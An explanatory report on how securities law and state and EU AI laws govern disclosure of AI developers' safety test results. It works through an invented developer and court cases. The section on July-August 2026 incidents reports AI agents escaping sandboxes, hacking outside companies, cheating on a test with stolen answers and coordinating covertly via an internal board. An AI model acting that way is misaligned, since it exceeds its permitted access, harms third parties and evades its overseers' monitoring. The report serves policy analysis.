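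The 40% chance of a delay is harder to leave out. Suppose a delay would cut the next quarter's revenue from $10 billion to $9.4 billion. If the delay were still likely when the company filed its quarterly report on day 45, management would probably have to discuss it. Management could say that safety work might postpone a major release and reduce revenue by about 6%, but it would not have to say that 12 of 20 novices had succeeded. Regular reports are therefore more likely to include the financial effect of a result than the result itself.

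Investors could wait longer for these reports under the SEC's *Proposal to Allow Optional Semiannual Reporting*, which would let a company replace its three quarterly reports with a single new Form 10-S. The new form would still include management's discussion and material updates to risk factors, according to White & Case's *SEC proposes to allow semiannual reporting for domestic issuers*.

Suppose a large developer learns of a result on 10 August, the day after filing its second-quarter report. Under the current rules, its next report is due on 9 November, about three months later. If it chose half-yearly reporting, its next report would be the annual one, due around 1 March, almost seven months after it learned of the result.

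The company could publish financial results voluntarily between semiannual reports, and the Form 8-K rules would still apply to those announcements, according to Mondaq's *SEC Releases Semi-Annual Reporting Proposal*. The law firm Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposes Rule Change to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* notes that material information may stay undisclosed for longer, which could make companies more cautious about opening trading windows. Evaluation staff, who already struggle to find a time when they may sell shares, would then have fewer chances to do so.

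The SEC may also reduce what the reports contain. In *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy* (2026), SEC chair Paul Atkins favoured rebuilding Regulation S-K around materiality. He thought a "materiality overlay" might help, which would let companies omit any immaterial information that an item calls for. It would not let them omit a material result. But Atkins said that to be material, information must at least help investors evaluate financial returns. A regulator who takes that view is unlikely to accept that a catastrophic risk is material when it has no visible effect on returns. Atkins was giving his own views, and the SEC had not adopted an overlay.

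### Form 8-K and the cybersecurity item

Between regular reports, a listed company must file a Form 8-K within four business days of certain events, such as a bankruptcy, the signing or termination of a material contract, or the departure of a chief executive. An alarming test result is not one of these events, but it may lead to one. If a listed developer postponed a model because of such a result and a large customer ended a material contract in response, the developer would have to report the termination, but it could do so without revealing the test result.

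The Form 8-K item closest to a dangerous capability result is Item 1.05, which the SEC added in 2023 for cybersecurity incidents. It covers unauthorised events on or through a company's information systems that endanger those systems or the data in them. The company must decide without unreasonable delay whether the incident is material and, if it is, disclose it within four business days of that decision. The US Attorney General can allow a delay if disclosure would threaten national security or public safety.

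Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins' SEC* (2026) reported that the item was still in force in January, although the SEC had recently dropped a high-profile case against the software company SolarWinds. A former SEC lawyer told Bloomberg Government that the SEC would always treat a complete failure to disclose a material breach as a core enforcement matter. The semiannual proposal would change how often companies file regular reports, but not which events trigger a Form 8-K.

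Suppose thieves break into the invented developer's systems and copy the weights of its unreleased model, which are the numbers that training produces and that anyone would need to run it. Item 1.05 fits well, because outsiders have taken perhaps the company's most valuable data. The uplift trial is not a cybersecurity incident, however far its result might move the share price, because authorised staff ran an authorised test and nobody endangered any system. A high score on a cyber evaluation is not one either, because the danger it reveals is mostly to other people's software.

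When a model breaks out of a test environment, the escape is arguably an unauthorised event on the developer's own systems, but most of the harm may fall on an outside company. If that company is listed, it has to consider filing its own Form 8-K, and investors might learn of the attack from the victim before the developer.

Item 8.01 also lets a company report any event that no other item covers, so a developer can announce a test result there but is not required to.

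### Article 17 of the EU Market Abuse Regulation

Article 17 contains the EU's duty to publish inside information promptly. Information qualifies if it is precise, not yet public and likely to have a significant effect on the share price. The issuer may delay only if it meets three conditions:

- Immediate publication would probably harm its legitimate interests.
- The delay does not conflict with its latest public statement on the same matter.
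- It can keep the information confidential.

A company that delays disclosing a result must tell its regulator about the delay once it publishes. If an accurate rumour shows that the result is no longer confidential, the company must publish at once.

If the invented developer were subject to Article 17 and the day 0 result qualified as inside information, it could probably delay publication while it checked the result. Delaying would be harder after day 12. Having announced a launch on day 30, the developer could not decide to postpone it and stay silent, because its silence would conflict with the announcement. Under US law, that silence would be a problem only if the earlier announcement had become misleading in a way the antifraud rule covers.

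Since 5 June 2026, Article 17 has required issuers in the EU to publish only the final event in a protracted process. Previously, they also had to publish each intermediate step that was itself inside information, or justify a delay. The EU's Court of Justice had held that such steps could qualify in *Geltl v Daimler* (2012), which concerned the departure of the carmaker's chief executive. The steps can still be inside information, so people who know about them still cannot legally trade.

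Lawyers could disagree about how this applies to testing. A developer could argue that the trial, the threshold decision and the government's review are all steps towards one final event, the decision to release the model, so it need not publish anything until it has made that decision. A regulator could reply that a surprising test result is a discovery, like the first drill core at Texas Gulf Sulphur, and is complete on the day somebody makes it. The regulator's argument seems stronger for the trial result, and the developer's for the committee meetings that follow.

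Article 17 applies to companies that have sought or approved trading of their securities on an EU market. It does not cover a US developer merely because Europeans buy its shares in New York.

### What AI safety laws require

Among the AI safety laws, California's SB 53 comes closest to requiring a company to publish a test result. A large developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. If the hypothetical developer released its model on day 30, it would have to publish something about the uplift trial by then. The summary could be brief, and the company could redact trade secrets and details whose publication would threaten security.

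If the company shelved the model, it would never have to publish that summary, but it would still have to give the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of the model. SB 53 applies to developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 computing operations, and has stricter rules for those with annual revenue above $500 million (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). Because the threshold is based on computing power, not ability, the law could miss a dangerous model that took less computing power to train.

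The table compares these duties with the two securities rules.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Company decides that a cybersecurity incident is material | Four business days after the decision | Public | None, though the Attorney General can allow a delay |
| EU Market Abuse Regulation, Article 17 | Inside information directly concerning the issuer | As soon as possible, unless the issuer may delay | Public | Only during a permitted delay |
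| California SB 53, model release | Release of a new frontier model by a large developer | At or before release | Public | Limited redactions |
| California SB 53, internal use | Assessment of catastrophic risk from a large developer's internal use | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from public records requests |
| California SB 53, incidents | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | Exempt from public records requests |
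| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Similar to California's |
| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incident | None yet; the law takes effect at the start of 2027 | State agency | Limits on what the agency may share |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | European AI Office | Officials must protect confidential information |

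The three state laws define a critical safety incident the same way, and a high score on a capability test does not meet the definition by itself. Under the EU code, a developer has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

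A confidential report to a government leaves the information nonpublic, as the day 20 briefing did in the invented case. Investors normally cannot even find out whether the company has filed such a report.

### The incidents of July and August 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later OpenAI said its own agents were responsible. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, and had escaped a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access.

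Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its Claude models had hacked three organisations. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, reported that in early August The Information revealed a breach involving a Meta model during a test by the contractor Irregular. Meta confirmed the incident and promised a full account once it had the facts. US senator Blunt Rochester (2026), who wrote to Meta about the incident on 7 August, dated its disclosure to 5 August and named the model as Muse Spark 1.1.

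OpenAI spoke after its victim had, Anthropic's review came after OpenAI's announcement, and Meta responded to a news report. The developers might have come forward anyway, but this order gives little reason to think a legal deadline prompted them.

Of the three state laws, only California's was in force at the time, and it may not have required a report. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines how the laws' shared definition of a critical safety incident applies to the Hugging Face breach. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, and nobody had reported harm of that kind. The fourth category has three elements, and an incident must meet all of them.

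First, the model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. OpenAI's agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers, but they might have been using every available means to finish the task. Second, the deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena thought the breach arguably qualified, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill in a controlled setting, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Third, the incident must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. They considered this the hardest element to satisfy, since the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage. They concluded that it was unclear whether the law applied.

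That reading of the text is persuasive, but it relied on what was public in July. On 5 August, according to Osmonbekov, OpenAI researchers said that the models had used an internal messaging board to help each other before the breach, without the company's knowledge. This makes the first element easier to argue, but it does not prove deception, because staff can miss messages that nobody tried to hide. The argument is weaker for Meta's incident, because Irregular had left internet access open by mistake and the model may not have had to subvert a control to get online.

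Arnold and Llerena would extend reporting to anything likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. Their examples include unexpected events, signs of advanced biological or cyber capabilities, and safety or security failures. Some capability test results would therefore be reportable even if nothing had gone wrong. Arnold and Llerena would keep the first report simple, allow more time for details in less urgent cases, and protect companies' confidential information.

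The EU duty looks like a better fit, because the code requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach whether or not the model deceived anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the code and Meta had not, though the AI Act itself also requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. However, the act's definition of a general-purpose model, which Kodama and Chen quote, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer could argue that the act doesn't cover a breach by an unreleased model in a test. OpenAI would find that harder to argue about GPT-5.6 Sol than about the unreleased model.

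Securities law formally treated the three developers differently. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private, so Form 8-K did not apply to them, and their confidential draft registration statements did not require them to announce events as they happened. But Anthropic was only a few months from its listing, when investors could hold it responsible for the accuracy of its registration statement.

Of the three companies, only Meta had to file a Form 8-K after certain events. Neither Osmonbekov's article nor Blunt Rochester's letter mentions an SEC filing about the incident, though Meta may have made one. The senator asked whether Meta had notified any federal agency and, if so, when and with what information. The news reached the public through the press.

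Item 1.05 probably did not require a filing, because the breach harmed another organisation's systems. Meta earns nearly all of its revenue from advertising, so one incident of this size was unlikely to be material to its shareholders. The best argument that it was material is that it could have damaged customers' trust in Meta's AI products. Meta had just launched Muse Code, an AI agent for programmers, and the technology analyst Patrick Moorhead told Osmonbekov that a loss of trust in frontier models would cause AI companies direct problems with customers. But Muse Code was a small part of Meta's business.

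Meta would next have had to consider the incident in a regular report. It usually files its second-quarter report around the end of July, so the next would be the third-quarter report in the autumn. If senior managers already knew of the breach in July, they should have considered it for the second-quarter report. Blunt Rochester asked for a timeline that would show when Meta first detected the breach.

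Anthropic is now listed, and the same incident would more likely be material to its shareholders than to Meta's, because Anthropic's business depends on customers trusting its models to work unsupervised. Even if it were material, no Form 8-K item clearly covers an attack by a company's own model on somebody else.

### The proposal for an AI-incident item

Strauss and colleagues proposed filling this gap with a new Form 8-K item for AI incidents, modelled on Item 1.05. A company would have to file when a development arising from the use of AI materially affected its operations, customers, compliance or finances. Their examples include a model that misprices loans, an outage that interrupts a service, and the sudden loss of an outside model that a product depends on. They also want SEC guidance on how existing rules apply to AI, a standing section on AI in annual reports, and tighter limits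 on how much money a company can raise while staying private.

In support, they collected 7,856 AI-related Form 8-K filings that 1,741 companies made between November 2022 and September 2025. Most concerned commercial deals and financial results, and safety rarely featured. A small language model sorted the filings with enough readable text by tone:

| Tone | Filings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 4,952 | 67% |
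| Negative | 1,367 | 18% |
| Neutral | 1,121 | 15% |

The largest technology companies contributed few of the filings. Amazon made 14 in almost three years, Meta 12, Nvidia 11, Microsoft 10 and Alphabet 9. Strauss and colleagues also found that companies often reported AI developments under Item 8.01, which is voluntary. They inferred that many companies did not know which item covered such news or whether it was material.

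The data show what companies chose or had to file, but not how much material bad news they withheld. Many Form 8-K items concern contracts and earnings, so one would expect a large share of filings to be positive even if every company obeyed the rules. To measure how much companies withheld, researchers would need a separate list of material AI incidents and a count of how many led to a filing. The brief also does not compare the language model's sorting with human judgments. Large companies may have made few filings because a deal or a failure has to be enormous to be material to a company like Amazon.

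The proposed item would have made little difference in the summer of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic were private, and Meta could have decided that the incident had no material effect on its business. The item also would not cover the invented uplift trial on day 0, because a score alone would not trigger it. It might apply on day 12, if the postponement had a material effect on customers or revenue. The suggested guidance goes a little further by having companies watch for unusual changes in measures such as how often a model produces harmful output or how often users defeat its safeguards. Their lawyers would then consider whether a filing was necessary.

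Experience with Item 1.05 gives reasons for caution, although Strauss and colleagues say that the cyber rule seems to have worked and that companies absorbed it easily. In its first months, some companies used Item 1.05 for incidents they had not found to be material, and in May 2024 a senior SEC official urged them to use Item 8.01 for those instead. In 2023 a criminal group complained to the SEC that one of its victims had not reported the group's attack, apparently to pressure the company to pay. In 2025 several banking associations asked the SEC to rescind the item, arguing that early publication interferes with the response to an attack. A developer that had to announce an AI incident within days might similarly publish before it understood what its model had done, or before other companies had fixed the flaws the model had exploited.

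Another objection is that the proposal would add a specific requirement just as the SEC is trying to remove such requirements. Atkins warned against prescriptive items that produce immaterial information, although he was discussing Regulation S-K and did not address this proposal. Strauss and colleagues also appeal to materiality and cite Atkins in support, but they differ from him on whether companies will disclose material information without a specific instruction.

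The filings give Strauss and colleagues some support on that question, because a voluntary item is a poor way to get companies to disclose bad news. Guidance is still the more realistic first step. The SEC could issue it without writing a new rule, and could explain when a safety test that delays a major product belongs in management's discussion of known trends. That would help investors in listed developers sooner than a new Form 8-K item would, though they still wouldn't see the test score.

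## When a safety statement misleads by leaving a result out

A company that has no duty to report a test result can take on that duty by talking about safety. After *Macquarie*, shareholders cannot sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over pure silence, but they can sue over a half-truth, an accurate statement that misleads because it leaves out a fact readers need to understand it. AI developers publish system cards, safety policies, risk reports and blog posts, and their executives discuss them in interviews, so shareholders can usually find a public statement to compare with an unpublished result.

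### What shareholders have to prove

The Ninth Circuit listed the elements of a typical claim in *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2021): a material misstatement or misleading omission, scienter, a connection with the purchase or sale of a security, reliance, economic loss, and proof that the deception caused the loss.

An omission is misleading if it gives a reasonable investor an impression that differs materially from the facts. A company that mentions its biology tests does not have to publish every score, but it does have to disclose enough to keep its statement from misleading investors.

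Scienter, meaning intent to deceive or recklessness, is often the hardest element to prove. Under a 1995 statute, shareholders must set out specific facts that make scienter at least as likely as any innocent explanation, usually before they can demand the company's internal documents. Their case therefore depends heavily on whether they can learn which executives saw a result, and when.

Few shareholders read system cards, but most do not have to show that they relied on one. In *Basic*, the Supreme Court accepted a presumption that the price in an efficient market reflects public statements, and that anyone who buys at that price therefore relies on them indirectly. The presumption helps buyers of publicly traded shares, such as Alphabet's or Microsoft's, but someone who buys OpenAI's shares privately would normally have to prove reliance directly.

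Suppose the invented developer's shares fall 3% when the truth about a misleading statement comes out, on a day when similar companies' shares fall 1%. The disclosure then arguably accounts for a loss of about 2% of the company's value, or $8 billion. Only people who bought shares after the misleading statement and still held them when the truth came out could claim part of that loss. The SEC can sue without proving that investors relied on the statement or lost money.

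### Statements that are not addressed to investors

A system card can support a securities fraud claim even though it is written for researchers, customers and governments. Under *Texas Gulf Sulphur*, a statement is connected with share trading if the company makes it in a way that is reasonably likely to influence investors. Courts have applied this test to technical information in medical journals when analysts who follow drug companies use those journals. Analysts read system cards for similar reasons.

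The strongest recent example is *In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation* (2025), which concerned GM's self-driving subsidiary, Cruise. Cruise had given reporters a misleading account of a road accident. It argued that the account was unconnected to GM's shares because GM had not made the statements and they did not mention its stock. The judge disagreed because the account appeared in widely read media and concerned the core of a business that analysts considered when they valued GM. By the same reasoning, a misleading blog post by Google DeepMind could support a claim by Alphabet's shareholders if the result it left out was material to a company of Alphabet's size.

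### General praise and specific claims

Courts call vague self-praise "puffery" and usually dismiss claims based on it, because investors know to discount it. In March 2018 Google discovered that a bug in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private profile data to outside developers for three years. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of people were affected. According to the shareholders who later sued, executives were warned in a memo that disclosure would attract regulators, and decided to keep the bug secret. In April the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that Google had a "very robust and strong privacy program".

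The Ninth Circuit dismissed the claims based on that remark and similar ones by other executives, even though the company was allegedly concealing the bug at the time. It considered the remarks too general to count as concrete descriptions of past or present facts. A court would probably treat "We take safety seriously" the same way, whatever the results of the latest uplift trial.

*SEC v. SolarWinds Corp.* (2024) shows what counts as a concrete statement. SolarWinds sells network management software, and in December 2020 it disclosed that hackers had hidden malicious code in its updates. For several years its website had carried a security statement for customers that described strict password rules and limits on employees' access to its systems. The SEC compared that statement with internal assessments and messages in which staff described weak passwords and excessive access.

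A federal trial judge in New York let the SEC's fraud claim over SolarWinds' security statement go ahead. It did not matter that SolarWinds had written the statement for customers, because investors could read it too. The judge dismissed the claims over press releases, blog posts and podcasts that praised the company's security in general terms. In November 2025 the SEC dropped the case before trial, saying this did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. The ruling is therefore one trial judge's view of allegations that the SEC never proved.

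For an AI developer, the equivalent of the password rules might be a claim that it runs an uplift trial on every model before release, or that outside evaluators test each model without safeguards. If internal records show that staff skipped the trial for one model, shareholders can prove that the first claim is false.

### Opinions about risk

"The risk is low" is an opinion, and an opinion can be wrong without being misleading. In the leading case, *Omnicare* (2015), a company that supplied drugs to nursing homes said in a registration statement that it believed its contracts were legal. The government later sued it over alleged kickbacks from drug manufacturers.

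The U.S. Supreme Court (2015) held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it proves wrong. But a reasonable investor may take an opinion to imply something about how the speaker reached it. The opinion can be misleading if the speaker leaves out facts about its inquiry or knowledge that conflict with what the investor would infer. For example, a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful could be liable if it never consulted a lawyer, or if its lawyers had told it the opposite.

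The Court also said that a company does not have to disclose every fact that cuts against its opinion, as Troutman's *In Omnicare, Supreme Court Draws Distinction Between Factual Misstatements and Factual Omissions* describes. Investors know that opinions often involve weighing conflicting evidence. One junior evaluator who thinks a model is dangerous would probably not make "the risk is low" misleading, but a contrary finding by the committee responsible for the decision very well might.

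*Omnicare* concerned registration statements, which have a stricter liability rule. Bloomberg Law's *Omnicare's Square Peg Problem* (2016) said it was unclear whether the test also applied to Rule 10b-5. The Second and Ninth Circuits have since applied it to Rule 10b-5 claims, although shareholders must still prove scienter.

The Second Circuit's decision in *Tongue v. Sanofi* (2016) is a useful comparison for confidential government testing. The drug company had publicly expressed optimism that its multiple sclerosis treatment would be approved, without mentioning that US regulators had repeatedly questioned the design of its trials, in which patients knew which drug they were taking. The court dismissed the claims because investors in drug companies expect regulators to raise concerns during a review, and Sanofi had not suggested otherwise. An AI developer could similarly say it expects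 to launch a model without listing every question from government testers. Its legal risk would be greater if it also said that the testers were satisfied.

### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in ability. It also disclosed "Model 2", an unreleased model that was noticeably better at many internal tasks and that staff used heavily for coding and generating data.

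Rule 10b-5 covered sales of Anthropic's shares even while the company was still private. Under *Omnicare*, an investor who read that a risk was "low" could reasonably assume that Anthropic had tests good enough to support the estimate. Anthropic explained that its tests were becoming less useful, so readers could discount the estimate themselves. If it had left this out, the estimate would have seemed better supported than it was.

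Disclosing Model 2 helped in a similar way. An assessment of "our models" that covered only the ones Anthropic sold would have left out a more capable model that its staff used every day.

Courts judge a statement by what the speaker knew when making it. Anthropic discovered its own models' break-ins only after OpenAI's announcement in July, so the change of estimate does not show that "very low" had been misleading. Likewise, if Anthropic later changed its mind about releasing Model 2, its statement that it did "not currently have plans" to do so would still have been true when it was made.

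"Low" has no agreed meaning, and the report gives neither a probability nor a definition, so shareholders would struggle to prove that the true risk was "moderate". They would do better to look for evidence that the people who chose the word did not believe it, or that they ignored a test result that contradicted it.

### Warnings about things that have already happened

Listed companies must describe their main risks, which now include AI. Bloomberg Government's *SEC's 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (2026) counted 444 S&P 500 companies that mentioned AI in their 2024 annual reports, up from 55 in 2019. Most of the discussion had moved to the risk factors section. These warnings typically say that something "could" or "may" happen, which can mislead if it already has.

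Alphabet's quarterly reports of April and July 2018 had this problem. They told investors that there had been no material changes to the company's risk factors, though Alphabet had already found the Google+ bug. Its previous annual report had warned that concerns about its privacy practices "could" damage its business. The Ninth Circuit held that shareholders had a plausible claim. Alphabet argued that it had already fixed the bug, but the court replied that the fix did not remove the consequences for a business built on users' trust. The court dismissed the claim over a remark by Alphabet's head of investor relations, which only referred listeners to the old risk factors and did not say that nothing had changed. Alphabet settled the case for $350 million in 2024.

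In *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023), the Ninth Circuit extended the principle. In February 2017 Facebook warned that improper access to users' data could harm its business. By then it had known for more than a year that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained such data in breach of Facebook's rules. Facebook argued that it had warned about harm to its business, and that no such harm had yet occurred. Two of the three judges rejected this argument because Facebook had presented the improper access itself as hypothetical. The third judge dissented because the warning did not claim that Facebook had been free of breaches.

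The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question. Other courts have been more lenient. The Sixth Circuit held in an unpublished decision that a warning about future harm is generally not a statement about the present, and the judge in *SolarWinds* dismissed the claim over that company's risk factors because those disclosures already described the dangers starkly. But many leading AI developers are in California, where the Ninth Circuit's rule applies.

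Suppose the invented developer's risk factors say that safety tests "could" force it to delay a model. If it has already postponed the launch when it files its quarterly report on day 45, repeating that sentence would present a real delay as only a possibility. The company could fix this by adding that it has already delayed one model.

A company's warning that criminals "could" misuse its models would remain accurate even after novices succeed in a trial, because the trial is not misuse. In the Facebook case, the court similarly dismissed claims over warnings unrelated to what Cambridge Analytica had done.

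### Technical terms and the Cruise case

A technical term can make a general claim specific enough for a court to check. Cooley (2026) treated the March 2025 ruling on Cruise as one of three decisions from that year that showed how courts would assess statements about AI. The case is also the closest parallel to a situation in which an AI developer's safety records contradict its public account.

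Cruise was central to GM's plans. In early 2021 it was worth about $30 billion, and GM projected that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by the end of the decade. Executives told investors that Cruise's cars were "fully driverless" and had "Level 4" autonomy. According to the shareholders, the cars often stalled in traffic, and remote staff had to assist them 2–4% of the time.

The judge had to decide which claims could proceed, taking the shareholders' allegations as true. The table shows her main decisions on what Cruise's executives had said.

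| Statement | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The cars were "fully driverless" | Dismissed | Investors would take this to mean that nobody sat behind the wheel, which was true |
| They kept "the human out of the loop" | Dismissed | It was plausibly false, but the complaint did not show that the executive who said it knew |
| They had "Level 4" autonomy | Allowed against Cruise and two executives | The cars plausibly failed the technical definition, and both executives had received detailed reports |
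| The car stopped after the accident | Allowed against Cruise and its chief executive | The chief executive knew that the car had moved again |

An engineering standard defines a "Level 4" car as one that does all of the driving itself within its intended conditions and reaches a safe stop when it cannot continue reliably. The judge could check the stalled cars and the remote staff against that definition. "Fully driverless" had no such definition, so she looked at how GM and Cruise had explained it. They had repeatedly said it meant there was no driver in the car.

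She also dismissed claims based on statements that Cruise's cars were safer than human drivers (Alston & Bird, 2025). The complaint described many errors by the cars but gave no figures for human drivers. An uplift trial has a comparison group, so it would supply the evidence these shareholders lacked. If the invented developer said its model gave novices no more help than ordinary tools, shareholders could point to 12 successes with the model and 5 without it.

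Whether an executive had to face the "Level 4" claims depended on what they had been told internally. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, received monthly figures on remote assistance and briefings on the most serious safety assessments, and staff said they called him almost every night about malfunctioning cars. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, sat on Cruise's board and received general updates, but the complaint did not show that she had seen the facts that contradicted "Level 4". A court had dismissed a similar case against Tesla in 2024, partly because the shareholders could not identify any document from which Elon Musk would have learned that his claims were false. At a large technology group, the head of the AI unit would therefore be more exposed to such claims than the parent company's chief executive.

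On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Vogt and other executives knew this within hours. The next day, Cruise gave the media a video that ended before the dragging and told them that the car had come to a complete stop.

Cruise's written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, also left out the dragging. Cruise gave the regulator the full video the same day but did not correct the report, even in a version filed ten days after the accident. On 24 October, California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permits, and Cruise publicly admitted what had happened. In November 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's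 Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

*New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) argues that the court used the regulatory record as a benchmark for Cruise's public statements and found the differences large enough to support claims of both falsity and scienter. The ruling is narrower, since nobody disputed that the accident statements were misleading, and most of the evidence of what Vogt knew came from a law firm's investigation that Cruise itself had published. Cruise's report to the federal regulator could not serve as an accurate benchmark because it left out the same information as the statements to the press.

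The judge saw no legitimate reason to withhold information about the dragging from some regulators, and treated the withholding as evidence of a cover-up. But California's rules helped Cruise on one point. Because they accounted for remote operators, investors had less reason to think that "fully driverless" meant no human help at all.

In February 2026 the judge dismissed the remaining claims against GM and its executives because the statements still at issue were not theirs, Bloomberg Law's *GM, Executives Escape Investors' Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026) reported. At the end of May, the investors were still seeking permission to sue as a class (Kim, 2026, *GM Investors Seek Cert. In Cruise AV Securities Fraud Suit*). No court has yet decided whether Cruise defrauded them.

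AI safety has few terms as well defined as "Level 4". A developer that says its model is below the "Critical" threshold is referring to a written definition, but the developer wrote it, and applying it takes judgment. Courts might treat the claim partly as a statement of fact and partly as an opinion. If the developer's committee had decided that the model was above the threshold, the claim would be false whether it was treated as fact or opinion.

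### What the invented company can say on day 15

Suppose the invented company's committee decides on day 12 that its model has crossed the biology threshold, and managers postpone the launch without announcing the delay. On day 15 a spokesperson says the company's models "undergo rigorous testing".

A court would probably dismiss a shareholder claim based on this statement. Shareholders could argue that people hear it as reassurance that the tests found nothing alarming, but the statement is true, it describes the testing and not the results, and "rigorous" is about as vague as Pichai's "robust". The table compares the statement with other things the company might say that day.

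| Statement on day 15 | Probable result |
|---|---|
| "Our models undergo rigorous testing" | Not misleading |
| "We believe our new model poses little biological risk" | Misleading, unless new safeguards give the company a sound basis for the belief |
| "Safety tests could delay a release" | Misleading under the Ninth Circuit's rule, because a test already has |
| "The new model is below our biology threshold" | False |
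| "No comment" | Treated as silence |

Context could change the first answer. If an analyst asks whether the biology tests have found a problem, and the chief executive replies that the company's models undergo rigorous testing, the reply sounds much more like a "no". Under Rule 10b-5, whether a statement is misleading depends on the circumstances in which it was made, so "no comment" would be safer. That answer works best if the company also gives it when the results are good.

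Whether the company acted with scienter depends partly on when it makes the statement. On day 3 only the evaluation team knows the result, so a communications office that calls the new model low-risk without asking them may be careless but is not obviously fraudulent. By day 15 senior managers also know the result, and if one of them approves the same statement, a court could attribute that manager's knowledge to the company.

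### A second record

Pao and colleagues, partners at Cooley, argue that new state laws will make contradictions like Cruise's easier to find. Developers will have to describe the same systems to the public, regulators and investors, on different schedules and in different formats. Shareholders can then compare the accounts.

New York's RAISE Act will require developers to publish a transparency report, which can be a system card, when they deploy a new model. Developers must also regularly send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The public report and the confidential summaries could differ without any intent to deceive. Pao and colleagues give the example of a chief executive who tells investors that incident reporting covers all AI systems built on the company's models, when the published report covers only one family of models. They advise companies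 to check investor statements for words such as "all" and "every", use each technical term consistently, and record the basis for every claim about AI before making it.

They also recommend plain, nontechnical language in public statements, because courts find it harder to test, though that could make safety reports less informative.

A Connecticut law could make scienter easier to prove. It requires large developers to give their officers and directors a quarterly summary of employees' anonymous reports about catastrophic risk. In the Cruise case, the "Level 4" claims against Barra failed because the complaint could not show that specific warnings had reached her. A director who had received such a summary would find that defence harder to use.

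A practical weakness of this argument is that shareholders cannot see much of the second record when they need it to survive a motion to dismiss. The reports to the state are confidential, and shareholders normally cannot demand copies from the company until their complaint has survived that motion. In the Cruise case, they had the law firm's report because Cruise released it. Confidential filings will therefore mainly help the SEC, which can demand documents during an investigation, and shareholders whose cases have passed that stage. Published system cards avoid this problem because anyone can compare them with an earnings call.

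Such lawsuits are still uncommon. Shareholders filed 16 securities class actions related to AI in 2025, up from about 7 in 2023, according to Cornerstone Research figures cited by Pao and colleagues. The SEC has brought 23 AI-related court actions since 2000, by Bloomberg Government's count, and only three involved public companies, all small.

Some of the new laws also prohibit false safety statements directly. The RAISE Act forbids materially false or misleading statements in reports to the state. California's SB 53 covers public statements too. It bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their own safety framework. SB 53 exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.

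SB 53 is easier to break than Rule 10b-5 in several respects. It applies to private companies that are not selling shares, it does not require anyone to have lost money, and an honest statement can violate it if it was unreasonable to make. The communications office that called the model low-risk on day 3 without asking the evaluation team might therefore have a defence under Rule 10b-5 but not under SB 53.

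The penalty is much smaller, however, at no more than $1 million per violation, or 0.00025% of the invented developer's market value. Only California's attorney general can enforce the law. A large listed developer faces a greater financial risk from shareholders, who could use the same false statement in a lawsuit over a fall in the share price.

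## Selling shares while test results keep arriving

A developer faces its strictest liability when it first sells shares to the public. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company can owe investors money for an error in its registration statement even if everyone involved was honest and careful. A first offering takes months, so a developer that tests models throughout training will probably get new results before the sale ends.

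### Liability without intent

Section 11 of the Act applies if a registration statement contains a material falsehood when it takes effect. It also applies if the statement omits a material fact that SEC rules require or that readers need to avoid being misled. In *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983), the Supreme Court called the company's liability "virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements". Directors, the executives who sign the statement and the underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) can defend themselves by proving that they investigated reasonably, but the company cannot.

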